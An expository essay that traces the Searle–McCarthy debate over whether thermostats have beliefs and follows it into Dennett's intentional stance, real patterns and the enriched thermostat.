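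Searle brought up the thermostat in a digression from his answer to the systems reply, a popular objection that the man in the room does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. He answered that his stomach would then understand things too, because someone could describe it as taking in and putting out information. He added that psychology has to distinguish mental systems from the rest, and that the difference must lie in the systems themselves. Otherwise an observer could treat hurricanes as mental and people as not. He cited McCarthy's sentence about thermostats as an example of how AI researchers blurred the difference.

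Searle read McCarthy as asking us to accept that "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the same sense as we, our spouses and our children do. Most of the other machines in the room would have them too, including the telephone, the tape recorder, the adding machine and the light switch. Searle said he would not argue against this, and simply asserted that the study of mind starts with facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies these facts is false.

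Searle suspected that people in AI who wrote that thermostats have beliefs did not take the claim seriously, and he proposed to do so for a moment. He asked readers to think for one minute about what would establish that a thermostat had real beliefs. Its beliefs would need direction of fit, propositional content and conditions of satisfaction, which for a belief are the circumstances that would make it true. They would also have to be able to be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. "The thermostat is not a candidate," he wrote. He added that if thermostats did have beliefs, strong AI would fail as a science of mind, because mind would be everywhere and the science was supposed to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

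Searle relies very little on the Chinese room in this passage. The Chinese room is an argument about programs, and a bimetallic thermostat has no program in the ordinary sense. The strip also responds to heat itself, whereas the man in the room only handles symbols. Searle did not think that such contact with the world helps. When the philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested in his commentary that the right causal links between symbols and things would be enough for meaning, Searle replied that egg foo yung could cause a certain symbol to appear and the man would still have no idea what it meant. But this test only works if there is somebody inside who could know or fail to know, and there is nobody inside a thermostat. Someone could therefore reject the Chinese room argument and agree with Searle about thermostats, or accept the argument and disagree with him about thermostats.

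### Is it a plain fact that thermostats have no beliefs?

Any theory of belief has to fit some clear cases, and most people think the thermostat clearly has no beliefs. Searle's inference is also valid, since if thermostats have no beliefs, a theory on which they do is false. But the inference cannot persuade someone who doubts that thermostats lack beliefs, as McCarthy did.

The commentator John Marshall objected that science could overturn Searle's claim that thermostats have no beliefs, just as it had overturned the claim that tables are solid. Searle answered that physicists had discovered something new about the insides of tables, whereas the relevant facts about thermostats are already well known. He agreed that his claim was empirical and could in principle be wrong, but said that showing this would take a discovery such as that "by some miracle thermostats had nervous systems" capable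 of supporting mental states.

Searle was right that inspecting the inside of a thermostat will not reveal a belief. But if all the physical facts are known, the dispute must be about which of them matter for belief, and a new theory can change how we classify a thing without any new facts about it. Mathematicians, for example, came to accept zero as a number without learning anything new about empty baskets. When Searle mentions nervous systems, he also brings in his own theory that intentionality is a biological product, like milk, so he can no longer treat the thermostat's lack of beliefs as a fact that comes before all theory.

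Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested that belief is a prescientific idea with no place in a future science of mind. Searle replied that even if a later science put thermostats and people on a single continuum, it would still be true that under our present concept people literally have beliefs and thermostats don't. That may well be so, but it is partly a claim about what a word now means. Searle also needed the stronger claim that people have something thermostats lack, however anyone describes them.

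### The features of real beliefs

Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But he held that cars, adding machines and programmed computers have no understanding at all, so his account sets a threshold and allows degrees only above it. The list of features in the thermostat passage looks like an attempt to say what that threshold is.

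Most of the features on Searle's list can't be used to test whether something has beliefs. Nervousness, dogmatism and superstition distinguish some beliefs from others, and plenty of beliefs have none of them. In Taylor's example, a man whose chair collapsed under him had believed it would hold him, but he wasn't anxious or dogmatic about it. Searle required only that such variety be possible, so perhaps he meant that a believer must be capable of it. But he also readily ascribed intentional states to dogs, and nobody has to show that a dog can be dogmatic before saying that it believes its dinner is in the bowl.

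A thermostat seems to fail the requirement of strength because its contact is either open or closed, but engineers could easily build a controller that meets it. A controller with several sensors could weigh their readings by reliability and store a probability of 0.9 that the room is below 19 °C, which would fall to 0.6 when the sensors disagreed. Its states would then be stronger or weaker in at least one good sense. Searle would presumably be no more willing to call this controller a believer, which suggests that strength was never his reason for excluding the simpler one.

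Direction of fit, propositional content and conditions of satisfaction differ from the other features on Searle's list, because on his theory every belief has them. The belief that it is raining has a certain content, it is supposed to match the weather, and rain satisfies it. Searle thought that a belief has no particular form, since people can express the same belief in many languages, so he was not objecting that a thermostat has no sentence inside it. McCarthy did not require internal sentences either. The thermostat's strip does change to match the room, and anyone can say when "The room is too cold" is true. It is unclear whether that condition belongs to the device or comes from the people who installed it. The list doesn't settle this, and Searle argued the point only in his response to the commentaries.

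### Would mind be everywhere?

In the sentence that Searle quoted, McCarthy wrote that having beliefs seems to be characteristic of most machines "capable of problem solving performance". Searle applied this claim to most of the machines in the room, but telephones and light switches do not solve problems in any ordinary sense, and McCarthy had written that it is hard to ascribe beliefs even to cars.

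The phrase "in exactly the same sense" is also Searle's. Earlier in the paper he had credited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of AI, with the view that computer cognition is exactly the same as human cognition, and said this was the sort of claim he would consider. McCarthy's test for legitimacy, that an ascription should express the same information about a machine as about a person, is fairly close to that view. But McCarthy had also said that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", which would be a strange thing to say of a person.

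Still, Searle had some basis for his light switch example, because a switch meets McCarthy's 1979 criteria about as well as a thermostat does. Suppose we say that a switch in the "on" position believes that somebody wants light, and that its goal is for people to have the light they want. Its belief changes only when a finger moves the switch, which is a bit like an observation. The switch then acts suitably by closing the circuit. The belief accounts for a change of state, so McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs does not rule it out. The switch lacks feedback, because the lamp does not affect it, but the criteria do not include feedback.

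Even if thermostats and light switches both had beliefs, psychology would still have a subject. Everything has a temperature, yet physicists can explain why the sun is hotter than the moon. Similarly, a psychologist who agreed with McCarthy could ask what people have that thermostats lack, and could answer with language, learning and beliefs about beliefs. Searle's complaint would be fair if McCarthy had held that people and thermostats are alike in every way that matters to the mind, but he did not. Searle's worry that beliefs depend on the beholder is harder to answer, because if an observer's convenience alone determined what has beliefs, psychologists would have no facts about belief to explain.

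Searle mentioned thermostats once more, in an argument against the idea that brains and computers are alike because both process information. If processing information involves understanding what the information is about, he argued, then computers don't do it. If it doesn't, then typewriters, stomachs, thermostats and rainstorms all do it, and we learn nothing about minds from the fact that brains and computers both do. This second case groups thermostats with rainstorms, but a thermostat uses the temperature of the air to control it, and a rainstorm does nothing comparable. Searle could accept this difference and deny that it has anything to do with minds.

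### McCarthy's reply

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, a draft commentary dated 16 April, McCarthy (1980) wrote that Searle had misunderstood him. He denied advancing a "pantheistic notion" that all machinery, including telephones, light switches and calculators, has beliefs. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it is the best way for somebody to express what they know about the system, and when the beliefs meet criteria like those he gave in 1979. He thought thermostats sometimes meet these conditions.

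This does exclude the light switch, since anyone who can use one can say everything they know about it in plainer terms. It also shifts McCarthy's emphasis. In 1979 he had treated ascribing beliefs to a thermostat as legitimate but hardly useful, while here he defended it as sometimes useful to people with a certain kind of knowledge. A child gains something from saying that a thermostat thinks the room is hot, but a heating engineer does not. That is no problem for McCarthy's question, which was when to ascribe beliefs. But it leaves him without an answer to Searle's demand for a difference in the systems themselves, because a device that had beliefs regardless of observers would still have them when the engineer looked at it.

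In McCarthy's own example, someone tells a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it will turn off the furnace. McCarthy thought this made proper use of intentional concepts the child already has. The child could work out that an ice cube would have the opposite effect, or that a candle in the far corner would not fool it, without having heard of bimetallic strips. However, some of the child's other expectations about fooling people would be wrong here. A parent fooled once by the candle would be suspicious the next time, but the candle works on the thermostat every time. McCarthy gave no rule for deciding which expectations about people to drop. He also did not explain what would make the thermostat wrong about the room, as "fool" implies, rather than right about the air next to it.

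McCarthy also said that a theory of belief should include thermostats just as the number system includes 0 and 1. He repeated the comparison in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft for the magazine *Psychology Today*, where he specified that the thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero.

This is probably his best answer to Searle's appeal to plain facts. Calling zero a number once sounded odd too, so the oddness of calling a thermostat a believer is poor evidence about whether a good theory will do so. But mathematicians could see what they gained by adding zero, while the gain from counting thermostats as believers was still only hoped for.

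McCarthy did agree with Searle on one point, that a program's ability to understand stories would not in itself explain how people understand them. He wrote that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is, and can at most illustrate a theory.

### The strip, the furnace and the whole system

Donald Walter, of the Brain Research Institute in Los Angeles, used the thermostat against Searle. In one version of the Chinese room, a man operates water pipes whose connections correspond to the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle had called it absurd to think that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese when neither of them does. Walter parodied this by pointing out that neither the bimetallic strip nor the furnace keeps the temperature within limits by itself, so by the same reasoning it would be absurd to think that the two together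 do. He added that Searle sees even though his retinas and optic nerves do not.

Searle replied that he could find no arguments in Walter's commentary, "only a few weak analogies". The analogies do show that a whole can have a property that none of its parts has, but Searle accepted this himself. An inflated tyre is elastic although its particles are not, and he thought that mental states belong to brains in much the same way. His main answer to the systems reply was to suppose that the man memorises all the rules and does the work in his head, so that nothing in the system is outside him. Searle claimed that the man still understands no Chinese. Walter's example also can't show that a strip and a furnace together *believe* anything, because we can check with a thermometer that they regulate the temperature, but we have no such check for belief.

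The example raises the question of what exactly is supposed to have the belief. Searle spoke of the metal on the wall. Rosenblueth and his colleagues defined purpose in ways that fit only the thermostat and furnace together, and if a belief has to lead to action, it may also require both. If a belief only has to be a state that varies with the temperature, the metal strip can have one by itself. McCarthy claimed that a thermostat with cut wires still knows whether the room is too cold, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a belief lead to action.

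McCarthy accepted the systems reply. He called the man who has memorised the rules Mr. Hyde and the conversational process he carries out Dr. Jekyll, after Stevenson's story. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. In the magazine draft, he compared this to a computer that executes only its machine language while a program running on it follows instructions in a different language. The argument gives little support to the claim that a thermostat has beliefs, because a bimetallic strip does not carry out one process by interpreting the rules of another. It therefore has no second process, like Jekyll, to which the belief could be ascribed.

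The disagreement about wholes and parts resurfaced in 1982, when Searle reviewed *The Mind's I*, an anthology that Daniel Dennett had edited with Douglas Hofstadter. Dennett replied in The New York Review of Books that Searle still misunderstood the systems reply, which claims that the whole system has powers the man lacks, not that bits of paper give the man's brain new ones. Dennett had made a similar point in 1980, when he wrote that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle thought this was as implausible as a man insisting that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. The digestion example suits Searle's argument because we know which organ digests food, but few people would say that a man's legs, rather than the man, go to the shops.

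### Intrinsic intentionality and the observer

Searle also had to explain why sensible people talk about thermostats as if they had beliefs. In the paper he gave examples of this kind of talk, including "The door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell". He wrote that our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to speak of them metaphorically as if they had intentionality. As it stands, this explanation is too broad, because a hammer extends our purposes as much as a thermostat does, yet nobody says that a hammer has beliefs.

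In his response to the commentators, Searle improved on his explanation of why we describe thermostats in mental terms. He argued that people design thermostats to perform functions that they themselves perform using their own intentionality. Before there were thermostats, somebody had to notice that the room was cold and put more coal on the fire. Thermostats now do that job, so it isn't surprising that we describe them with some of the same words.

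Explaining why people say that thermostats have beliefs doesn't show that they are wrong. To show that, Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality from observer-relative ascriptions of intentionality. Actual mental states have intrinsic intentionality, such as Jimmy Carter's belief in 1980 that he could win the election. Observer-relative ascriptions are ways of speaking about things that figure in our activities but have no mental states. For example, the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining, but only the people who use it have thoughts about the weather. Searle wrote that McCarthy had confused observer-relative ascriptions of beliefs to thermostats with ascriptions of intrinsic beliefs.

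The comparison between thermostats and sentences is only partly right. If German speakers agreed to use "Es regnet" for snow, the sentence's meaning would change even though the ink on the page did not. But if a family forgot what its thermostat was for, the contact would still close at 19 °C and the room would still get warmer. So when McCarthy said that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, much of what he reported did not depend on observers. Whether the contact *ought* to be closed in a cold room may depend on them, and therefore so may whether a thermostat with a candle under it has made a mistake. Searle dealt with this very briefly, writing that functions are always relative to an observer and never intrinsic. That is a strong claim to make about hearts, for instance, which pumped blood long before anyone studied them.

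Searle had a further reason for treating thermostats and animals differently. He thought that we ascribe intentionality to dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. We would also ascribe it to a robot that behaved just like a person, but only until we could explain the robot's behaviour without it. We can already explain the thermostat's behaviour that way, but with a complete neuroscience we might one day be able to explain human behaviour that way too. Searle avoided the conclusion that people lack intentionality by insisting on the first-person point of view, since people know what mental states are partly by having them. His answer gives no method for finding out whether anything else has a point of view.

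### Three beliefs and a cryptogram (1983–1990)

The exchange continued for another decade, mostly indirectly. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, the second of his Reith Lectures for BBC radio, Searle (1984) presented the Chinese room and recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. By Searle's account, McCarthy answered that it had three: it's too hot in here, it's too cold in here, and it's just right in here.

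The story is fairly close to McCarthy's view, since he had written in 1983 that we may imagine a thermostat to have "exactly three beliefs". But in his papers the beliefs are about "the room", while the story has "in here". People say "in here" about the place where they are, and McCarthy had denied that a thermostat has any beliefs about itself. The joke in the lecture depends on picturing a small person on the wall, which McCarthy's theory did not require.

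In the same draft, McCarthy explained why he would not begin by defining a mind and then checking which machines have one. If the definition included most of the qualities of the human mind, no present machine would pass, the inquiry would end, and we would lose the help that our everyday psychology gives us in understanding machines. Searle would have been content to stop at the conclusion that no present machine has a mind.

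In a further draft, McCarthy (1986) described our ordinary notions of belief and desire as structure that people infer from behaviour. Children ascribe beliefs to other people and to animals because this explains what they do, and children can do this without knowing anything about neurons. AI researchers then take the step Searle objected to, treating intelligence abstractly and ignoring some aspects of human intelligence, such as how cocaine affects it. McCarthy called this a bet, which is more modest than Searle's phrase "discovery of strong AI". McCarthy (1987) also headed a passage "Ascribing (Weak) Mental Qualities to Machines". He may have included "weak" to concede that whatever a thermostat has is less than what a person has.

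In a January 1990 article for *Scientific American*, Searle returned to the observer's role in interpreting symbols. He imagined getting bored in the Chinese room and interpreting the symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window interprets them as predictions about the stock market. He thought there was no limit to such interpretations, because the symbols have no intrinsic meaning.

In a draft titled *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1990) replied that cryptographers know a text of any substantial length can't be reinterpreted at will. If someone decides that the Chinese character for "dog" means IBM, it has to mean IBM the next time it occurs too, and the first sentence has already restricted what the characters around it can mean. The alternative reading soon breaks down. Simple substitution ciphers in English generally have only one solution once they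 are longer than about 20 letters. One could invent a language in which a long Chinese conversation is a stock-market prediction, but the description of that language would be about as long as the conversation and would grow with it.

McCarthy thought, as he had in 1979, that the same holds for beliefs and goals. Suppose we can explain most of what a system does by ascribing certain beliefs and goals to it and assuming that it does what it believes will achieve those goals. A substantially different set of beliefs and goals is then very unlikely to also explain it, about as unlikely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. He wrote that we can choose whether to say the system "really has" the beliefs, but that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to each other.

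McCarthy's cryptogram argument is a good reply on behalf of a system that can hold a conversation, but he limited it to systems with a substantial amount and variety of behaviour. A thermostat is like a cryptogram too short to have only one solution. This is true even if it runs for thirty years, because each cycle repeats the last one and rules out no further interpretations. "The room is too cold", "This strip is cool" and "It is time to burn gas" all fit a closed contact equally well on the last day and on the first. So if McCarthy was right about cryptograms, Searle may have been right that observers choose what a thermostat believes, but wrong to think that they have such a choice for every system.

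### As-if intentionality and consciousness

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) Searle revised his distinction. A thirsty man has intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence for "I am thirsty" has a real meaning, but one that derives from the people who speak French. A lawn that needs watering is not literally thirsty, and people only speak as if it were. Searle called this as-if intentionality and said that it is not a kind of intentionality. In 1980 he had put thermostats and sentences together under observer-relative ascriptions, but on the revised scheme the thermostat has only as-if intentionality, like the lawn.

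Searle warned that without this distinction everything would have a mind. Water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to get to the bottom by the easiest route, so it would have goals and beliefs about the slope. But water and thermostats differ in a way Perry had already described. A stream that runs into a hollow stays there, whereas a heating system offsets disturbances. Someone could count offsetting disturbances as having a minimal goal and still deny that streams have goals, so Searle's warning applies only to people who accept every as-if description that fits.

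Searle thought a real believer has a connection with consciousness that an as-if believer lacks. In 1979 he wrote that only beings capable of conscious states are capable of intentional ones, but admitted that he did not know how to demonstrate it. By the early 1990s he had an argument for what he called the connection principle, according to which an unconscious state can be a belief only if it is the sort of state that could in principle become conscious.

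The argument begins with the observation that beliefs and desires represent things under particular aspects. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. Their behaviour does not show which of these they want, because they reach for the same glass either way, and Searle held that no description of their nerve cells could settle it either. When a thought is conscious, the thinker is aware of its aspect. But while a belief is unconscious, as most beliefs are during sleep, the only thing going on is the activity of nerve cells. Searle concluded that an unconscious belief can have its aspect only because the brain can produce the corresponding conscious thought.

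The thermostat illustrates the first part of this argument, since nothing in it seems to determine whether it represents the room as too cold or the strip as cool. The step to consciousness is less secure. Searle had to assume that no facts about a state's causes, history or use could fix its aspect, while other philosophers were trying to specify such facts. His argument also depends heavily on the words "in principle", because he allowed that a belief could remain a belief even if brain damage permanently kept it from consciousness. Only its likeness to other brain states that do become conscious seems to make it a belief, but that likeness is a fact about nerve cells, and he had said that such facts are not enough.

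Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suspected that the resistance to machine beliefs was really about feeling. In his 1980 commentary, he wrote that it did not bother him much to hear that a computer knows or understands something. It bothered him a little more to hear that a computer believes something, and much more to hear that it feels love, rage or pain. He thought these states were all equally intentional, so he concluded that his discomfort depended on how subjective they were. If other people react as he did, some of their certainty that thermostats have no beliefs may really be certainty that thermostats have no feelings.

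In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether it is like anything to be a thermostat. He speculated that experience might accompany information wherever there is any, so that a thermostat with three states (heating, cooling and neither) might have three experiences, far simpler than any human experience. Whether a thermostat has experiences is a different question from whether it has beliefs. Experiences that simple need not be about anything, and so need not be true or false, while a thermostat can have beliefs in McCarthy's sense without having any experience. For someone who accepts Searle's connection principle, the thermostat's lack of experience would be enough to show that it has no beliefs. If it did have experience, that would remove one reason for denying it beliefs, but would not by itself be a reason for ascribing any.

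## Dennett's use of the thermostat (1971–2009)

Daniel Dennett started with observers who want to predict what a system will do, whereas Searle looked for belief in inner states that only a conscious being could have. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), which McCarthy later cited for views like his own, Dennett described three strategies for predicting behaviour and called them stances. His example was a chess-playing computer, and he did not mention thermostats. Ten years later he used thermostats to argue that only a long series of small steps separates simple controllers from believers.

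### One thermostat, three predictions

The thermostat in the earlier example turns the furnace on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Someone opens a window on a winter evening while the furnace is off.

From the physical stance, a predictor works from the actual state of the object and the laws of nature. She measures the thermostat's strip, looks up how much brass and steel expand, calculates the pull of the magnet, and finds that the two halves of the contact will meet at 19 °C. Dennett thought this method would work in principle even on a chess computer, though nobody could handle that many variables. A predictor can foresee a breakdown only from the physical stance, because she has to examine the thermostat's actual condition to discover, for example, that dirt in the contact will keep the furnace off.

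From the design stance, an observer ignores whether the thermostat contains a bimetallic strip, a tube of mercury or a chip, and assumes that each part will do its job. She sees that the dial is set to 20 °C, knows that this model switches on one degree below the set point, and predicts that the furnace will start at 19 °C.

From the intentional stance, she treats the thermostat as a rational agent. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the steps. She works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. This agent wants the room to be at about 20 °C and is well placed to notice that the room is cooling. It will come to believe that the room is too cold, so it will turn on the furnace. (Jonathan Bennett gave a similar account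 of a thermostat set to 65 degrees in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, before adding a condition of his own.)

The intentional stance alone does not fully provide this answer. Assuming that the thermostat is a rational agent does not imply that it will act at 19 °C rather than 19.5 °C, so the predictor has to take the dead band from the design. The stance can also mislead. Someone in a cold house may turn the dial up to 28 °C as though this would make the thermostat try harder, but the furnace is either on or off. For this device, the design stance gives everything the intentional stance gives, as well as the dead band.

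Unlike the thermostat, the best chess computers had by 1971 become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, according to Dennett. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the machine to make it.

### From "Intentional whatnots" to true believers

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He wrote that doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs are misplaced, because the definition doesn't say that it does. Whether people call what they ascribe to it beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots", they predict the same moves. They can also take one stance when playing against the computer and another when repairing it. Searle later complained about something close to this when he said that such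 ascriptions depend on the observer.

The 1971 paper also contains some requirements that a thermostat barely meets. An intentional system must draw some inferences, since otherwise we couldn't use its beliefs to predict what it will do. Dennett allowed a trade-off between beliefs and rules. Suppose a mouse sees a cat to its left and goes right. We can ascribe to it either the belief that it had better not go left if there is a cat there, or a rule that takes it straight from seeing the cat to the decision. In McCarthy's account, the thermostat had no belief that sending for heat would warm the room. Dennett's scheme would fill this gap with a rule that leads from "The room is too cold" to sending for heat. But if a device has only one such rule, the rule is hard to distinguish from an ordinary cause.

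Dennett also observed that we hedge more about a creature's beliefs when its behaviour is less adaptable. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, and we say it "believes" that thing is its mother, with the verb in quotation marks. The same candle can cause the same error in a thermostat every day for thirty years, so the verb surely needs quotation marks there too.

By 1981 Dennett had a bolder thesis, that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He wanted to keep something from each of two views that most people took to be incompatible. On the realist view, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person. On the other view, which he called interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent, and whether someone has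 a belief depends on what one is interested in. Dennett argued that belief is perfectly objective, but that people can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance and can confirm it only by seeing how well the stance works.

Dennett began with a list of things on which the intentional stance works. He included people, mammals, clams, apple trees, which he described as cautious about concluding that it is spring, and even lightning, which an electrician had told him always wants to find the best way to ground. He included the thermostat because, as he put it, it will turn off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He did not try to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to treat as if they did, because he thought the work would never end, or would end only by decree.

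### The lectern

Dennett's definition is broad, but it still has to exclude some things. He illustrated the problem during a lecture, using the lectern as his example. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If that is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one.

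Dennett disqualified the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no additional power to predict what it will do. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we made up beliefs and desires to fit. The same reasoning excludes a stone more securely than McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs did. A stone that warms up in the sun was awkward for McCarthy, because a belief that it is sunny would account for a change inside the stone. That belief fails Dennett's test, because attributing it to the stone does not help us predict how warm the stone will get.

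The thermostat is harder to classify because the intentional stance gives a householder some predictive power and an engineer none. Dennett called the intentional interpretation a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with little mechanical aptitude, and admitted that engineers can manage without it. But he thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view and not from that of a cleverer one. He answered that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

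This answer addresses whether the stance's predictions succeed, but the predictions about the lectern also came true every time. Dennett excluded the lectern because the stance added nothing to what people already knew, and what people already know varies from person to person. To count the thermostat as a believer but not the lectern, without making belief relative to observers, he needed a fixed standard for measuring how much the stance adds.

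### Martians who need no beliefs

The philosopher Robert Nozick had put a sharper form of the difficulty to Dennett. Suppose Martians were so intelligent that we were to them as simple thermostats are to clever engineers. They could follow every particle on Wall Street and predict days ahead what ink marks would record the closing Dow Jones average, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. If the engineer's knowledge means that the thermostat has no beliefs, the Martians' knowledge would seem to mean that we have none either, at least from their point of view.

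Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something objective. They can predict the exact finger movements and vocal cord vibrations of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He compared them to a person who hasn't understood how an engine works because he has never realised that different kinds of spark plug fit the same socket. In his view, the pattern in the stockbroker's case can be described only from the intentional stance.

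Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They listen as a woman answers the telephone, hears that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles off. To him the Earthling's success looks like magic. Dennett noted a flaw in this story, since a Martian who makes a bet with an Earthling is already treating him as someone with beliefs and desires. But he argued that beings who observe, theorise and communicate must view themselves as intentional systems, so the Martians must have the concept even if they don't apply it to us.

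The reply is good but incomplete. A Martian who can calculate what the stockbroker did could also calculate that the order would still have gone through if the stockbroker had used his other hand. After enough such calculations, the Martian lacks only a short description of what the cases have in common. Dennett then has to show that this description picks out something in the world and is not just a convenience for slow thinkers.

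It is also unclear how far the reply supports attributing beliefs to the thermostat. A Martian who worked out the behaviour of one bimetallic strip would miss the pattern that McCarthy found across thermostats, but anyone can describe that pattern from the design stance, without mentioning belief. If Dennett is right that the stockbroker's order has no such alternative description, people and thermostats differ in a way that does not depend on how clever the observer is.

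### Patterns that save bits

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say exactly when a pattern is real. He had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points but worth taking seriously because they help to describe real forces. He contrasted these with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

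Dennett's main illustration is a set of six pictures, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which makes five black squares, and then added random noise, more to some pictures than to others. Sending a picture dot by dot, as a bit map, takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending the printing rule with a list of exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88, takes fewer bits. The list grows with the noise, and for the noisiest picture the rule and its exceptions take up as much space as the bit map. Dennett took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counted a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

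That last clause makes the gain objective. Creatures with other senses or interests might never notice the squares, but the shorter description would still exist. Nobody is perfectly rational, so the pattern of someone's beliefs and desires will have exceptions, which correspond to the noise, but the pattern can still be real.

A thermostat's behavior clearly passes the test. Suppose someone records the room temperature and the position of the thermostat's contact every minute for a day. The contact column has 1,440 one-bit entries. A person who has the temperatures can replace the whole column with one bit for the starting position and the rule that the contact closes at 19 °C, opens at 21 °C and otherwise stays as it was. This description is much shorter, so the pattern is real, and it would be real even if nobody had ever heard of thermostats.

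But this rule does not mention beliefs. An account of what the thermostat believes and wants could generate the same column, but it would need the same two temperatures and a few more words. A day's record of a lectern can be shortened even further, to "It did not move". So the test confirms that there are real patterns in all these cases, but not that any of them is a pattern of belief. To show that, one would have to compare the intentional description with its best rival, not only with the bit map. The thermostat has a rival description that is at least as short, while nobody has one for the telephone call about the wine.

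Dennett called his position mild realism and placed it between Jerry Fodor's view that the pattern of belief must be a pattern of structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that it exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Tyler Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns* (2022), still found it unclear how realist this position was. He proposed a stricter criterion, which requires that a short program be able to compute the interpretation under which the physical system has the pattern.

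### The same mechanism on a tank or a train

Even if the thermostat's pattern were one of belief, the question of what the beliefs are about would remain. Dennett took this up in the later part of "True Believers". "Going along with the gag", he granted the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. Some are about whether the room is too cold or too hot, some are about whether the boiler is on or off, and one is that starting the boiler is the way to warm the room.

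The beliefs about the boiler are doubtful even as part of a gag. McCarthy had held that a thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on. The mechanism supports him, since no part of it detects whether the boiler is lit. The closed contact is at best a signal for the boiler to light, which it may fail to do.

Dennett thought the whole list imputed too much, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. So he stripped the beliefs of their interpretation. What remains is that the thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. With a different input and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train:

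| | Room | Tank | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the room | the tank | the train |
| F | warm | full | fast |
| G | cold | empty | slow |
| K | turn on the boiler | open the inlet valve | open the throttle |

To adapt the thermostat to the tank, an engineer would replace the strip with a float and run the wire to a valve. The contact, the magnet and the one bit of memory could stay, because nothing in them fits one column of the table better than another. Dennett concluded that a heat sensor and a boiler connect the thermostat to the world too weakly to give its "belief-like states" any rich meaning.

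### The enriched thermostat

Dennett then imagined connecting the thermostat to the world in more ways. He gave it an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also had it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each of its states can now follow from many others and serve as a premise for further conclusions.

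As a result, the letters A, F and G become harder to fill in. For example, low water in a tank does not make people huddle and shiver, and trains do not slow down because it is December. In logic, a model of a set of sentences is an assignment of things and properties to their symbols that makes all the sentences true. Dennett argued that each addition reduces the number of models that fit the system's internal states. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, though others remain possible in principle. We then say that the system has beliefs about heat and about this very room, partly because we cannot imagine anywhere else it would work.

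Dennett described the fit between a system and its environment as running in both directions. If we hold the internal state of a rich system fixed, only a very specific environment will suit it. If we instead let its state change and move it to a new environment, its senses will detect the difference and put it into a state that suits the new environment. A simple thermostat moved from a room to a tank doesn't detect the change and keeps operating as before.

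This second requirement answers the objection that a close fit is not enough to make a state about something. A key with enough cuts fits only one front door, but nobody thinks the key is about the door. The key fails this requirement because it does not change when its owner carries it to another house.

The extra senses also help with the old problem of whether the thermostat's state is about the room or only about the strip. The simple device responds in the same way to a cold room and a cold strip. In the enriched device, a candle under the strip makes it indicate a warm room while the people there are still shivering. If the system relies on the evidence from the people and turns on the heat, its state no longer just follows the strip, and there is a reason in the device itself to say that the strip's reading of the room was wrong. That reason does not depend on what the householder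 wants the device to track, and it is probably the best part of Dennett's example.

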